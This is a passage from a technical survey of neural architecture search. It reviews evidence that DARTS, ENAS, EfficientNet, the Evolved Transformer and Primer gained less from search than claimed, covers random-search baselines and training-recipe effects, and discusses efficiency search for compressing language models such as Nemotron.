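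Zela and colleagues linked the failure to the final step, in which DARTS replaces each mixture with a single operation. They measured how sharply the validation loss curves as the scores change. The sharper the curve, the more harm rounding the scores to a single choice can do. Across 24 networks from one of the spaces, this curvature had a correlation of 0.87 with test error. Stopping the search when the curvature began to rise cut the average error in the noise space from 6.95% to 4.17%.

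Stronger penalties on large weights during the search also cut the error on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, from 20.6% to 18.0%. They made no real difference on CIFAR-10 with the original search space, the setting for which Liu and colleagues had developed DARTS. The original settings therefore suited CIFAR-10, the dataset on which most people judged the method, but a user with a different dataset could easily have got a poor cell.

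### An ordinary LSTM, properly tuned

Melis and colleagues had already raised doubts about searched designs in 2017, when they retested the recurrent cell from the first controller search against an equally tuned LSTM. They used Google's Vizier service to set the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and several forms of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Tuning even these few settings took thousands of training runs.

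On the Penn Treebank, a four-layer LSTM scored 1.4 points of perplexity better than the searched cell, with 24 million weights in each. The team retrained its best models from new random starting points and concluded that a gap of one point was statistically robust. However, the searched cell had only one layer in this test, and a one-layer LSTM scored 59.5 to the searched cell's 59.7, so depth may explain part of the lead. The fairest reading is that a search through thousands of candidates had found nothing better than the LSTM, a design from 1997. Training methods made a much larger difference. Pham and colleagues list an LSTM from 2014 that scored 78.4 even with 66 million weights.

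On other text, the searched cell fell further behind. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, a dataset about twice as large, was 69.8, compared with 65.9 for the LSTM. On Enwik8, where the models predict single characters, it scored 1.40 bits per character against the LSTM's 1.31, though the gap shrank to 0.03 for larger models. Melis and colleagues suggested that the search might have fitted the cell to the Penn Treebank. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) independently reported a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank for a plain LSTM, about a point better than the previous record.

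The later searched cells did better than this, but LSTMs also improved. By 2018, an LSTM with a richer, hand-designed output layer had reached 56.0, which Liu and colleagues considered comparable to the 55.7 of their searched cell.

### Random search with a fair budget

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested two versions of random search in the DARTS search spaces, giving it about as much computing time as DARTS. The first stopped bad runs early. It trained each random design for one epoch, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this up to 300 epochs. It tried more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10 and more than 300 on the Penn Treebank, whereas earlier baselines had tried between one and 24.

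The second version took the shared network from ENAS and removed the controller. It picked a random design for each batch of training data and updated the weights that design used. Then it scored thousands of random designs with the finished weights and kept the best. Scoring an image cell took less than a minute on average, compared with 19 minutes for early stopping and four hours for the full training runs in the DARTS baseline.

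| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 (text) or 24 (images) random designs, from Liu and colleagues | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| ENAS, as retested by Liu and colleagues | 58.6 | 2.91% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

Random search with shared weights beat DARTS on text and came within 0.07 points of it on images. These figures slightly overstate its performance. A second run on the Penn Treebank scored 56.5, and six runs on CIFAR-10 gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%, so the published run was the best of the six. Li and Talwalkar had also adjusted several of the method's settings beforehand. Even so, a method with neither a controller nor continuous scores did about as well, which suggests that those components add little. When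 Zela and colleagues compared the same random method with the original DARTS on twelve combinations of search space and dataset, the random method did better on nine.

Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 papers introducing new search methods at leading conferences since 2018 provided enough to reproduce its results exactly. Half came with their search code, but none of those included the random seeds, the numbers that fix every random choice in a run. Li and Talwalkar's own experiments with seeds showed how much luck can matter. DARTS runs four searches, briefly trains the cell each one produces, and selects the best. In one repetition, the cell that ranked first after 100 epochs ranked last after 600.

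### How well shared weights rank candidates

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared designs selected by leading search methods with designs picked at random from the same spaces, and found that on average they performed about equally well. They gave two reasons. The search spaces contained few bad designs, and rankings based on shared weights did not reflect how the candidates would perform when trained separately. With such rankings, even a better search strategy could not reliably find the best design.

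The distortion arises because, as *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out, a single set of weights has to serve every candidate, which keeps any one of them from reaching its best performance. A design that would do very well with its own weights can therefore look mediocre in the shared network.

Shared weights still carry some information. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found that, within a fixed time budget, their benefit was inconsistent and small on average. In one search space, a run guided by shared weights had a 61% chance of beating ordinary random search, compared with 50% if the weights were no help. A paper that reports a single run can easily miss or exaggerate an advantage this small.

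### Training tricks and a narrow search space

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, separated the contribution of the search from that of everything around it. They took eight methods with public or shared code and search times under four processor-days, including ENAS and DARTS. For each method and each of five image datasets, they ran eight searches and also drew eight random designs from the same search space. They then trained both groups in exactly the same way and computed

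$$RI = 100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of searched designs}-\text{accuracy of random designs}}{\text{accuracy of random designs}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, this relative improvement ranged from −0.48% to 0.74%. Across all 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched designs did worse than the random ones 13 times. The random designs were average ones, with no selection, so this result is more damaging to the search methods than a tie with random search would be. It applies only to low-compute methods, and the study did not rerun the large controller and evolution searches.

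To isolate the effect of training, Yang and colleagues then trained each of eight random cells from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 in ten ways. These ranged from a plain 600-epoch run to one with every common trick, including Cutout, automatically chosen image distortions, extra filters and 1,500 epochs. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between the simplest and fullest methods, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 had been 0.69 points. With the fullest method, the best random cell reached 98.15% accuracy, only a quarter of a point below the best published result.

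One reason is that the DARTS space contains hardly any bad networks. The team trained 214 random ones with the usual procedure, and their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, averaging 97.03%. Replacing the list of operations with a deliberately poor one, including 11×11 convolutions, lowered the accuracies by only 0.18 points. People had decided in advance how the cells stack into a network, and that design seems to account for most of the accuracy.

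Differences this small are hard to tell from noise. When the team trained 32 of the designs twice with different random seeds, about a quarter of all pairs changed order. Changing the number of cells had a similar effect, moving some designs up to 18 places in the ranking. This is a problem for DARTS, which searches with 8 cells and builds the final network with 20.

### Wiring at random

The NASNet search space fixes many choices by hand, such as the number of inputs to each node. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, removed many of these rules and did not search over the wiring. They generated random graphs with methods from graph theory and turned each graph into a network. Each node added up its inputs using learned weights, applied the same kind of 3×3 convolution and sent the result along all its outgoing links. The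 small networks chained together several of these graphs, each with 32 nodes.

The best generator, the Watts–Strogatz model, puts the nodes in a ring, links each to its two nearest neighbours on either side, then redirects each link to a random node with a probability of 75%. Xie and colleagues trained five networks from this generator and reported the average rather than the best result. The networks averaged 74.7% accuracy on ImageNet, using about 580 million operations per image. Searched networks with similar numbers of operations had scored 74.0% (NASNet-A), 74.5% (AmoebaNet-A) and 73.1% (DARTS), although AmoebaNet-C reached 75.7%. The team matched the length of training, but other differences in how each group trained its networks could still explain gaps this small.

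At the largest size tested, the random networks scored 81.6%, compared with 82.8% for AmoebaNet-A, which used nearly 50% more operations and trained for more than twice as many epochs. These figures don't rule out the possibility that a search can find something random wiring doesn't.

Accuracy depended more on the choice of generator than on which of its networks was drawn. Networks from the same generator usually differed by a few tenths of a point, whereas the averages for different generators ranged from 70.7% to 73.8% in a shorter test. People had chosen the generators and tuned their one or two settings by trial and error. Xie and colleagues concluded that architecture search had not automated design, because human effort had moved from designing networks to designing the process that generates them. They disputed Google researchers' claim that their search designed good models "from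 scratch".

### Benchmarks and harder tests

Researchers responded in part by reducing the computation needed for fair comparisons. NAS-Bench-101, which Chris Ying and co-workers released in 2019, is a table of about 423,000 architectures and their accuracies. A search method can look up a score instead of training a network, and all methods share the same search space and training recipe. Yang and colleagues recommended it for this reason. NATS-Bench (2020) extended the approach to three image datasets and ran search algorithms 500 times, whereas earlier papers had often reported one run.

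*NATS-Bench* also compared weight-sharing methods, training the shared network with the same settings each time. Sampling candidates and testing each with the shared weights was more robust than picking the operation with the highest score, as DARTS does. These tables cover only small search spaces because researchers have to train every candidate, and a method that performs best there may not do so in a space where good designs are rare.

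Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, asked for two baselines in every paper. Random sampling draws one design and returns it, which shows how good the space and the training recipe are without any search. Random search scores randomly drawn designs in the same way as the new method, so comparing the two shows what the method itself adds. White and colleagues recommend both random search and local search as baselines. Local search repeatedly tries small changes to the current design and has done well in both small and large spaces.

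White and colleagues, however, cite studies in which random search performed poorly on large search spaces. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) made the comparison more realistic by requiring the final network to meet a target running time. The random baseline considered only designs within one millisecond of that target and trained 15 to 30 of them, which took about as much computation as one search with shared weights. The results varied by task, but weight sharing did clearly better on some large, realistic problems. It can therefore be worth its complications when the search space is wide enough to contain many poor designs.

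Reporting has also become stricter. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a design and a conventional search then tries to improve it. The paper reports the best design from the second stage separately, excluding the language model's own, so a search that improves nothing is not credited with the starting design.

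## EfficientNet and search for efficient networks

Because the earlier searched cells had proved slow on phones, Google researchers put running time into the reward, as *MnasNet* describes. A controller like the one behind NASNet proposed about 8,000 networks. A program trained each one on ImageNet for five epochs and timed it on a real Pixel phone, and the controller learned to maximize

$$ACC(m)\times\left(\frac{LAT(m)}{T}\right)^{w}.$$

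Here $ACC(m)$ is the accuracy of network $m$, $LAT(m)$ is its measured time per image, and $T$ is the target time, 75 milliseconds. The team had noticed that doubling a network's running time usually raised its accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, and they chose the exponent $w$ so that this change would leave the reward the same. This requires $1.05\times 2^{w}=1$, so $w$ is about −0.07.

The search scored networks on their short training runs, but the published final accuracies show how the formula trades accuracy against time:

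| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Time per image | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (human design) | 72.0% | 75 ms | 0.720 |
| MnasNet-A1 | 75.2% | 78 ms | 0.750 |
| MnasNet-A3 | 76.7% | 103 ms | 0.750 |
| NASNet-A | 74.0% | 183 ms | 0.695 |

For MnasNet-A3, the time factor is $(103/75)^{-0.07}=0.978$, and $0.767\times0.978=0.750$. MnasNet-A3 is 1.5 points more accurate than MnasNet-A1 but 25 milliseconds slower, and these differences cancel, so the search scores the two models equally. MnasNet-A1 ran about 1.8 times as fast as an enlarged MobileNetV2 that was slightly less accurate.

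MnasNet changed the search space as well as the reward. The new space divides the network into blocks, each with its own type of convolution, filter size and number of layers, whereas the old one repeated a single cell. With the new reward and the old space, the search found a network that scored 72.0% in 100 milliseconds, no more accurate than MobileNetV2 and slower. The rest of the gain came from the new space, which people had built around MobileNetV2. A block could have one layer more or fewer than in MobileNetV2, and 25% more or fewer filters. The search was still useful within that space, because networks that repeated a single type of layer all had a worse balance of speed and accuracy.

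The best design also depended on the speed target. For a target of about 22 milliseconds, a new search found a network with 66.0% accuracy, while a scaled-down MnasNet-A1 reached 64.1%. But each search used 64 of Google's TPU chips for four and a half days, and searching for larger networks would have taken far more computation.

### A searched network and a hand-made scaling rule

Tan and Le (2019), both members of the MnasNet team, searched only once, at a small size, to save computation. In *EfficientNet*, they used MnasNet's search space to find a network called EfficientNet-B0, then enlarged it by formula into seven more, B1 to B7. They weren't targeting a particular device, so their reward used the number of operations, with a target of 400 million, instead of running time on a phone. EfficientNet-B0 resembles MnasNet but is slightly bigger.

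The formula enlarges three things together: depth (the number of layers), width (the number of filters in each layer) and resolution (the side of the input image in pixels). A single number $\phi$ sets how far to go:

$$\text{depth}\times 1.2^{\phi},\qquad \text{width}\times 1.1^{\phi},\qquad \text{resolution}\times 1.15^{\phi}.$$

Doubling the depth doubles the computation. Doubling the width quadruples it, because each layer has twice as many inputs and filters. Doubling the resolution also quadruples it, because the image has four times as many pixels. One step therefore multiplies the computation by $1.2\times1.1^2\times1.15^2\approx1.92$. Tan and Le found the three constants with a small grid search around B0, requiring that one step roughly double the computation.

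B0 takes images 224 pixels wide, and one of its stages has three layers with 112 filters each. A full step increases these to 258 pixels, 3.6 layers (rounded to four) and 123 filters, and raises the computation from 0.39 to about 0.75 billion multiply-adds. Seven steps give 596 pixels and 37.5 billion multiply-adds, close to B7's 600 pixels and 37 billion.

| Network | How people obtained it | ImageNet accuracy | Weights (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) |
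|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | human design | 76.0% | 26 | 4.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | search | 77.1% | 5.3 | 0.39 |
| NASNet-A | search, then stacking | 82.7% | 89 | 24 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | search, then formula | 82.9% | 19 | 4.2 |
| AmoebaNet-B | search, then enlargement | 84.3% | 557 | not listed |
| EfficientNet-B7 | search, then formula | 84.3% | 66 | 37 |

The AmoebaNet-B accuracy is from Tan and Le's paper and is 0.1 points lower than the figure in the GPipe paper. On a single processor core, EfficientNet-B7 took 3.1 seconds per image, compared with 19.0 seconds for AmoebaNet-B.

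Several changes produced these results. One was the scaling rule. When Tan and Le enlarged B0 to about 1.8 billion multiply-adds, it reached 81.1% accuracy with the rule and at most 79.1% when they increased only depth, width or resolution. The rule also helped networks designed by hand, though less. With four times its usual computation, ResNet-50 reached 78.8% with the rule and 78.1% with extra layers alone. The search that produced B0 added little to the earlier MnasNet search, since MnasNet-A3 had already scored 76.7% with about as many operations as B0. Tan and Le also credited training settings customized for EfficientNet, and their comparison took the older networks' accuracies from earlier papers.

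### Retraining the old networks

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and its 76% accuracy came from a training recipe of that time. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) changed only the training. They trained for 600 epochs instead of 90, distorted the images more heavily, and used a different optimizer and loss. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.4%. EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.0% with the same recipe, so the searched network went from one point ahead of ResNet-50 to more than three points behind.

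That reversal overstates the case against the search, because Wightman and colleagues had tuned the recipe for ResNet-50. The same recipe lowered B4's accuracy from 82.9% to 81.6%. They showed how much such tuning can matter by comparing ResNet-50 with an image Transformer of about the same size. ResNet-50 was 0.3 points more accurate under the recipe tuned for it and 1.2 points less accurate under the recipe tuned for the Transformer. B0 also uses about a tenth as many operations as ResNet-50. ResNet-18 is a fairer comparison by that measure, but it reached only 71.5% with the new recipe and still needed more than four times as many operations as B0.

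In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus, Zoph and colleagues (2021) studied larger networks. They closely matched EfficientNet's training set-up and raised ResNet-200's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% by changing only the training. Two small architectural changes that people had introduced by 2018 raised it to 83.4%, between EfficientNet-B4 and B5, so training supplied about three quarters of the total improvement.

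Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, compared EfficientNets with their own networks, called RegNets, under a plain training recipe. They trained every network for 100 epochs with no regularization except a penalty on large weights. They designed the RegNets through a mixture of sampling and human judgement. They drew 500 random designs at a time, trained each for ten epochs and looked for what the good ones had in common, such as later stages being wider than earlier ones. Turning these patterns into rules cut the number of possible designs from about $10^{18}$ to about $3\times10^{8}$. For each network size, they then kept the best of only 25 random designs.

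| Size (billions of multiply-adds) | EfficientNet, retrained | RegNetY |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75.1% (B0) | 74.1% |
| about 4 | 78.8% (B4) | 79.4% |
| 8 to 10 | 78.5% (B5) | 79.9% |

B0 kept a one-point lead at the smallest size, where the search had been run, but the larger EfficientNets produced by the scaling formula fell behind. The plain recipe probably exaggerates this, because large networks need more regularization, and B5 scored almost five points below its published accuracy. Still, the pattern suggests that the search found a very good small network and that much of the family's reputation at larger sizes came from the original training recipe.

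### Counted operations and measured speed

EfficientNets save more arithmetic than time. Wightman and colleagues timed networks on one graphics processor after training them all with the same recipe:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Multiply-adds (billions) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 76.4% | 3.7 | 4,863 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.0% | 0.4 | 3,702 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 4.1 | 2,537 |
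| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.4% | 1.0 | 1,787 |

ResNet-50 runs 1.4 times as fast as EfficientNet-B2, even though it does four times as much arithmetic. EfficientNets rely on depthwise convolutions, which apply each filter to a single channel of the image data instead of to all of them. This needs few multiplications but produces large intermediate results, and the chip spends its time moving them in and out of memory. Bello and colleagues found a ResNet that matched B6's accuracy of 84.0%. It used 1.8 times the operations and 3.8 times the weights, but it trained 2.7 times as fast on TPUs and used less than half the memory. Radosavovic and colleagues measured a RegNet that was about five times as fast as B5 on a graphics processor.

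The scaling rule was partly at fault. Tan and Le had derived it from a small network, and Bello and colleagues found that such rules can change with the length of training. Widening a ResNet worked best in runs of ten epochs, but deepening it was clearly better in runs of 350. They also found that very large images added little accuracy for the computation they required. Reducing EfficientNet's image size while keeping its depth and width improved the balance of speed and accuracy.

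Tan and Le (2021), in *EfficientNetV2*, accepted much of this criticism and changed what the search rewarded. The new reward multiplied accuracy by $S^{-0.07}$ and $P^{-0.05}$, where $S$ is the measured time of a training step and $P$ is the number of weights. They also added an operation that replaces the depthwise convolution and the small convolution before it with one ordinary convolution. The effect on B4 shows why a search was useful here:

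| Stages of B4 with the ordinary convolution | Multiply-adds (billions) | ImageNet accuracy | Training speed (images per second per TPU core) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 82.8% | 262 |
| Stages 1–3 | 7.5 | 83.1% | 362 |
| Stages 1–5 | 21.3 | 83.1% | 327 |
| Stages 1–7 | 34.4 | 81.7% | 254 |

Using the operation in the early stages increases the arithmetic by two thirds but makes training 38% faster. Using it everywhere reduces both speed and accuracy. The search sampled up to 1,000 networks to find a good mixture, and Tan and Le note that random search would have been enough because the search space was small.

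Tan and Le advertised that EfficientNetV2-M trained 11 times as fast as B7 at comparable accuracy, but part of that speedup came from a new training schedule, which starts with small images and gradually enlarges them. In their own comparison, the schedule alone cut B7's training time from 139 hours to 54. Under the same schedule, EfficientNetV2-M took 13 hours and reached 85.1% accuracy, against 85.0% for B7, so the new architecture made training about four times as fast. It also ran three times as fast after training. Some of the architecture's training gain was also human work, because they capped the image size and added layers to the later stages by hand when they enlarged the network found by search.

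People could also redesign an ordinary network to beat B7. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, began with ResNet-50. Modern training raised its ImageNet accuracy to 78.8%, and changes borrowed from image Transformers, such as larger filters and fewer activation functions, raised it to 82.0% with about the same amount of computation. A large version of this network, ConvNeXt, equalled B7's 84.3% and processed 147 images per second against B7's 55, though it had three times as many weights. The newer searched network, EfficientNetV2-L, remained ahead when both were trained on the usual ImageNet set, reaching 85.7% at 84 images per second, compared with 85.5% at 50 for the best ConvNeXt. After training on a much larger set of photographs, the two families were about equally accurate at similar speeds. In 2022, one of the best image networks for its speed was still a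 searched one, but a few researchers had come close by hand.

### Cutting language models to fit their hardware

Since then, this kind of search has found a use in language models. Companies run a finished model so many times that even a modest saving per answer is worth a long search. NVIDIA's Puzzle method starts with a trained model, called the parent, and looks for cheaper versions of its layers. As Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, explain, the program swaps one alternative layer at a time into the otherwise unchanged parent and measures the damage. It then chooses one option $o_l$ for each layer $l$ to solve

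$$\min_{o_1,\dots,o_L}\ \sum_{l=1}^{L}s_l(o_l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{l=1}^{L}c_l(o_l)\le C,$$

where $s_l$ is the measured damage, $c_l$ is the cost in time or memory, and $C$ is the budget. Standard software for such selection problems can find the best combination. Afterwards, the team repairs the smaller model by distillation, which means training it to reproduce the parent's output probabilities.

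The method needs little compute because it never has to test whole combinations. *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* (2026) applies the idea to a small language model with 24 layers and seven alternatives for each, which makes more than $10^{20}$ possible models but only 168 single swaps. However, the method assumes that the damage from separate swaps adds up. Suppose that shrinking layer 3 causes damage of 0.02 and shrinking layer 9 causes 0.03. The program predicts 0.05 for shrinking both, but the true figure could be higher if layer 9 had been making up for what layer 3 lost. Bercovich and colleagues therefore cut their model in three rounds, with distillation and fresh measurements after each. The resulting model averaged 69.1 over ten tests, compared with 68.5 when they cut it all at once.

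The parent model, Nemotron-3-Super, is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, the experts, and a router sends each token (word fragment) to 22 of them. The search could make the experts in a layer narrower or use fewer of them at a time. It cut the layers unevenly, leaving some with 9% of their active expert capacity and others with 62%. The model shrank from 120.7 billion weights to 75.3 billion. On a machine with eight graphics processors, the smaller model produced about twice as much text per second as the parent when each user received 100 tokens a second. Its average accuracy across a broad set of tests was 70.7%, compared with 71.9% for the parent. On a single older processor, it could serve eight requests at once, each with a million tokens of context, while the parent could serve one.

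*Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) reports larger speedups for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model. On a single H100 processor, the compressed version ran 2.82 times as fast with long inputs and outputs and 2.44 times as fast with shorter ones. Much of the speedup came from removing experts and shortening the attention window of some layers, which freed memory for more simultaneous requests. The original model often left room for only one.

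Yuxian Gu and co-workers at NVIDIA introduced Jet-Nemotron in 2025. Their method, which they call post neural architecture search, also begins with a trained model. It keeps some of the trained weights fixed and searches for more efficient replacements for the attention layers, which require a lot of computation on long texts. *LLMForge* (2026) applies hardware-aware search to small language models that run on local devices.

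In October 2026, NVIDIA released a model cut to fit 24 gigabytes of memory. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), the designers converted the memory limit into a target number of weights, then reduced a 120-billion-weight parent model to 74 billion. They chose the architecture by gradient descent, much as in DARTS. One part of the loss measured how much the smaller model's outputs differed from the parent's, and another kept the design near the target size.

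The search's contribution to these compressed models is less clear than their total speedup. Distillation accounted for much of the accuracy recovered in Puzzle, and the comparison of one round with three doesn't show whether the search works better than cutting every layer equally. Other methods also produce speedups of this size. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that storing numbers in a four-bit format instead of sixteen bits made the model 2.43 times as fast while keeping more than 99% of its accuracy on the median test. Puzzle's doubling of speed is in addition to any gain from such a change, since Bercovich and colleagues compared both models in the same four-bit format.

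Search for efficiency is therefore a solid success in a narrow field, typically making an already good design two to four times more efficient. It has worked better than search for accuracy partly because efficiency is easier to measure. A program can time an untrained candidate on the actual chip in moments, with nearly exact results. When candidates can copy a trained parent network, the program can also, without training each one from scratch, estimate how much quality it loses.

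## Searched Transformers and the problem of scale

In 2017 a Google team introduced the Transformer, which soon replaced recurrent networks such as the LSTM in most language work. Each of its layers has two main parts. The attention part computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens and mixes their values according to how well the query and keys match, so a pronoun can draw on the noun it refers to. The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each token separately. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019), also from Google, used architecture search to look for a better Transformer.

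### Starting from the human design

The search covered a translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, and its decoder, which writes the translation. Each was a stack of identical cells made of two-input blocks, as in NASNet. The search space held about $7\times10^{115}$ designs. The team made sure it included the Transformer, which they put in the starting population. Evolution then worked much as it had for images, except that it removed the worst design in each sample instead of the oldest.

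The search had to start from the Transformer to improve on it. Smaller test searches that began with the Transformer found networks with an average perplexity of 4.50. Those that began with random designs reached only 5.23, worse than the Transformer's own 4.75.

Training one Transformer of the standard "base" size for English–German translation took ten hours on one TPU chip. The team tried using less data or stopping early, but neither predicted the final result well enough. They therefore gave candidates more training in stages:

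1. The first 5,000 candidates train for 60,000 steps each. The population's average score becomes the first hurdle.
2. The next 5,000 also train for 60,000 steps, and those that beat the hurdle train for another 60,000. The average score of the longest-trained candidates becomes the second hurdle.
3. The last 5,000 face both hurdles. Those that clear the second train for a further 120,000 steps.

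More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates never passed the first hurdle, so the search took 979 million training steps instead of 3.6 billion. In the smaller tests, hurdles did only slightly better than giving every candidate the same amount of training, which produced perplexities of 4.53 to 4.61 for the same total computation.

The winning design, the Evolved Transformer, kept the later part of each cell almost unchanged. In the earlier part, it added wide convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring tokens, and arranged some of them in parallel branches. Its advantage in translation was greatest in small models:

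| Approximate size (millions of weights) | Transformer, BLEU | Evolved Transformer, BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 61–64 | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 210–222 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

So and colleagues suspected that the largest models were overfitting, meaning they had learned details specific to the training data. In another set of runs, using more layers instead of wider ones brought the gain back to 0.3 points. Their best model scored 29.8, above the previous record of 29.7.

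An early version of the paper claimed twice the efficiency in operations at the largest model size. The final abstract dropped this claim and instead reported equal quality with 37.6% fewer weights. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, later measured a 1.6-fold reduction in operations, but training was only 1.1 times as fast on graphics processors and 1.3 times as fast on TPUs.

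### What the search cost

The search became better known for its carbon emissions than for its design. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that it had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. They used published figures, multiplying the 979 million steps by the time per step of the large Transformer on eight P100 graphics processors to get 274,120 hours. They then applied a global average for data-centre overhead and the US average for emissions per kilowatt-hour.

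Patterson and colleagues showed that this calculation assumed larger training runs than the search had used. The search trained the base Transformer, which needs 2.3 times less computation per step than the large one, and used batches one eighth the size. Correcting these two assumptions alone cuts the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to 15.2 tonnes. The search also ran on more efficient chips in a more efficient data centre than the estimate assumed. It used 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate and about as much as three passengers' return flights between San Francisco and New York.

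The Evolved Transformer's three designers also co-wrote the correction, so they had an interest in a low figure. But a separate row in Strubell and colleagues' original table supports them. It gives the search's running time on Google's chips as 32,623 hours, which almost exactly matches the 200 chips running for 6.8 days that Patterson and colleagues report. Strubell and colleagues gave no emissions for this row because Google had not published the chips' power use. They did estimate the rental price at $44,000 to $147,000, and that is the right range for this search, not the $0.9 million to $3.2 million they estimated for graphics processors.

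Strubell and colleagues also questioned whether a gain of 0.1 BLEU points over the previous record was worth the expense. The answer depends on how often people reuse the design. Google used it for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, and Patterson and colleagues calculated that this saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had produced. That implies a third less energy than an ordinary Transformer would have used, compared with the 25% saving they had measured for translation. Even at 25%, the emissions saved would have been about ten times those of the search.

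### A common test for Transformer changes

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used models included few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) re-implemented many of these changes in a single Google codebase. They compared them with a baseline Transformer of 223 million weights, keeping either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly constant, along with nearly all the training settings. They measured each model's loss on web text and its results on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

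Most changes made no meaningful difference. The Evolved Transformer ended with a loss of 1.863, slightly worse than the baseline's 1.838, and ran 12% fewer training steps per second despite needing fewer operations. It did better than the baseline on language understanding (73.7 against 71.7) but much worse on summarization (10.8 against 17.8). Both scored 26.6 BLEU on English–German translation, the task the search had optimized for.

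The fixed training settings may have held the Evolved Transformer back, because So and colleagues had given each architecture the learning-rate schedule that suited it best. To test how much tuning could help, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of another design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the baseline. The team also asked the inventors of 12 changes to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

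Most of the changes that helped were small, made the model larger or slower, or were first developed in the same codebase. People had designed most of the changes tested, so poor transfer was a problem for architecture research in general, including automated search.

One component that did become common is Swish, an activation function that Google researchers found by automated search in 2017. In the test, Swish by itself did no better than the standard function, with a loss of 1.847. Combined with a gate, a second signal that scales the first, it produced SwiGLU, which had the lowest loss of any activation function tested, at 1.789. Llama and several other families of open language models use SwiGLU. Most of the improvement seems to come from the gate, since the same gate with a human-designed function had a loss of 1.792.

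### Primer: two changes worth keeping

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) describes a new search that used much smaller parts. Each candidate was a program made of basic operations, such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not on the list, although a program could build it from the other operations. Most programs in such a space are useless. Among random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The search therefore started from copies of the Transformer again.

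The evolutionary search selected programs for the lowest perplexity within a fixed training time. A change that doubled the time per step could still improve the score if it more than halved the number of steps needed to reach a given perplexity. The search tried about 25,000 programs, each with about 35 million weights. Hurdles, which stopped weak candidates early, kept the average test to 1.1 hours on one chip.

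The winning program contained useful, useless and harmful changes. Multiplying some values by −1.12 had no effect, and making queries and keys share weights generally hurt performance. The researchers tested the changes separately in two codebases and recommended the two that helped most reliably.

The more effective one concerns the ReLU, a function in the feed-forward part that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Primer squares the result. Inputs of −2, 0.5 and 3 become 0, 0.25 and 9 instead of 0, 0.5 and 3, so strong signals count for more and weak ones for less. The other change adds a small convolution to attention. It blends each number $q_t$ in a token's query with the corresponding numbers for the two preceding tokens,

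$$q'_t = w_0\,q_t + w_1\,q_{t-1} + w_2\,q_{t-2},$$

where training sets the weights $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Keys and values get the same treatment.

The best-known claim for Primer is that it cut training computation by a factor of 4.2. Google's *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) repeated the figure. It comes from a comparison with the original version of T5, a Google language model, at 537 million weights. So and colleagues also trained a T5 with three improvements that Narang and colleagues had found effective, including SwiGLU:

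| Target perplexity | Original T5 (chip-hours) | Improved T5 (chip-hours) | Primer (chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

To reach the first target, the original T5 needed 3.4 times as much compute as the improved T5, which needed only 1.2 times as much as Primer. At the harder target, Primer's advantage grew to a factor of two. For models of a fixed size, this ratio depends on how long the training lasts, because both learning curves flatten out and the weaker model needs ever more steps to catch up. David So and colleagues warned that anyone could inflate the ratio by training the baseline too long, so they copied T5's published training plan.

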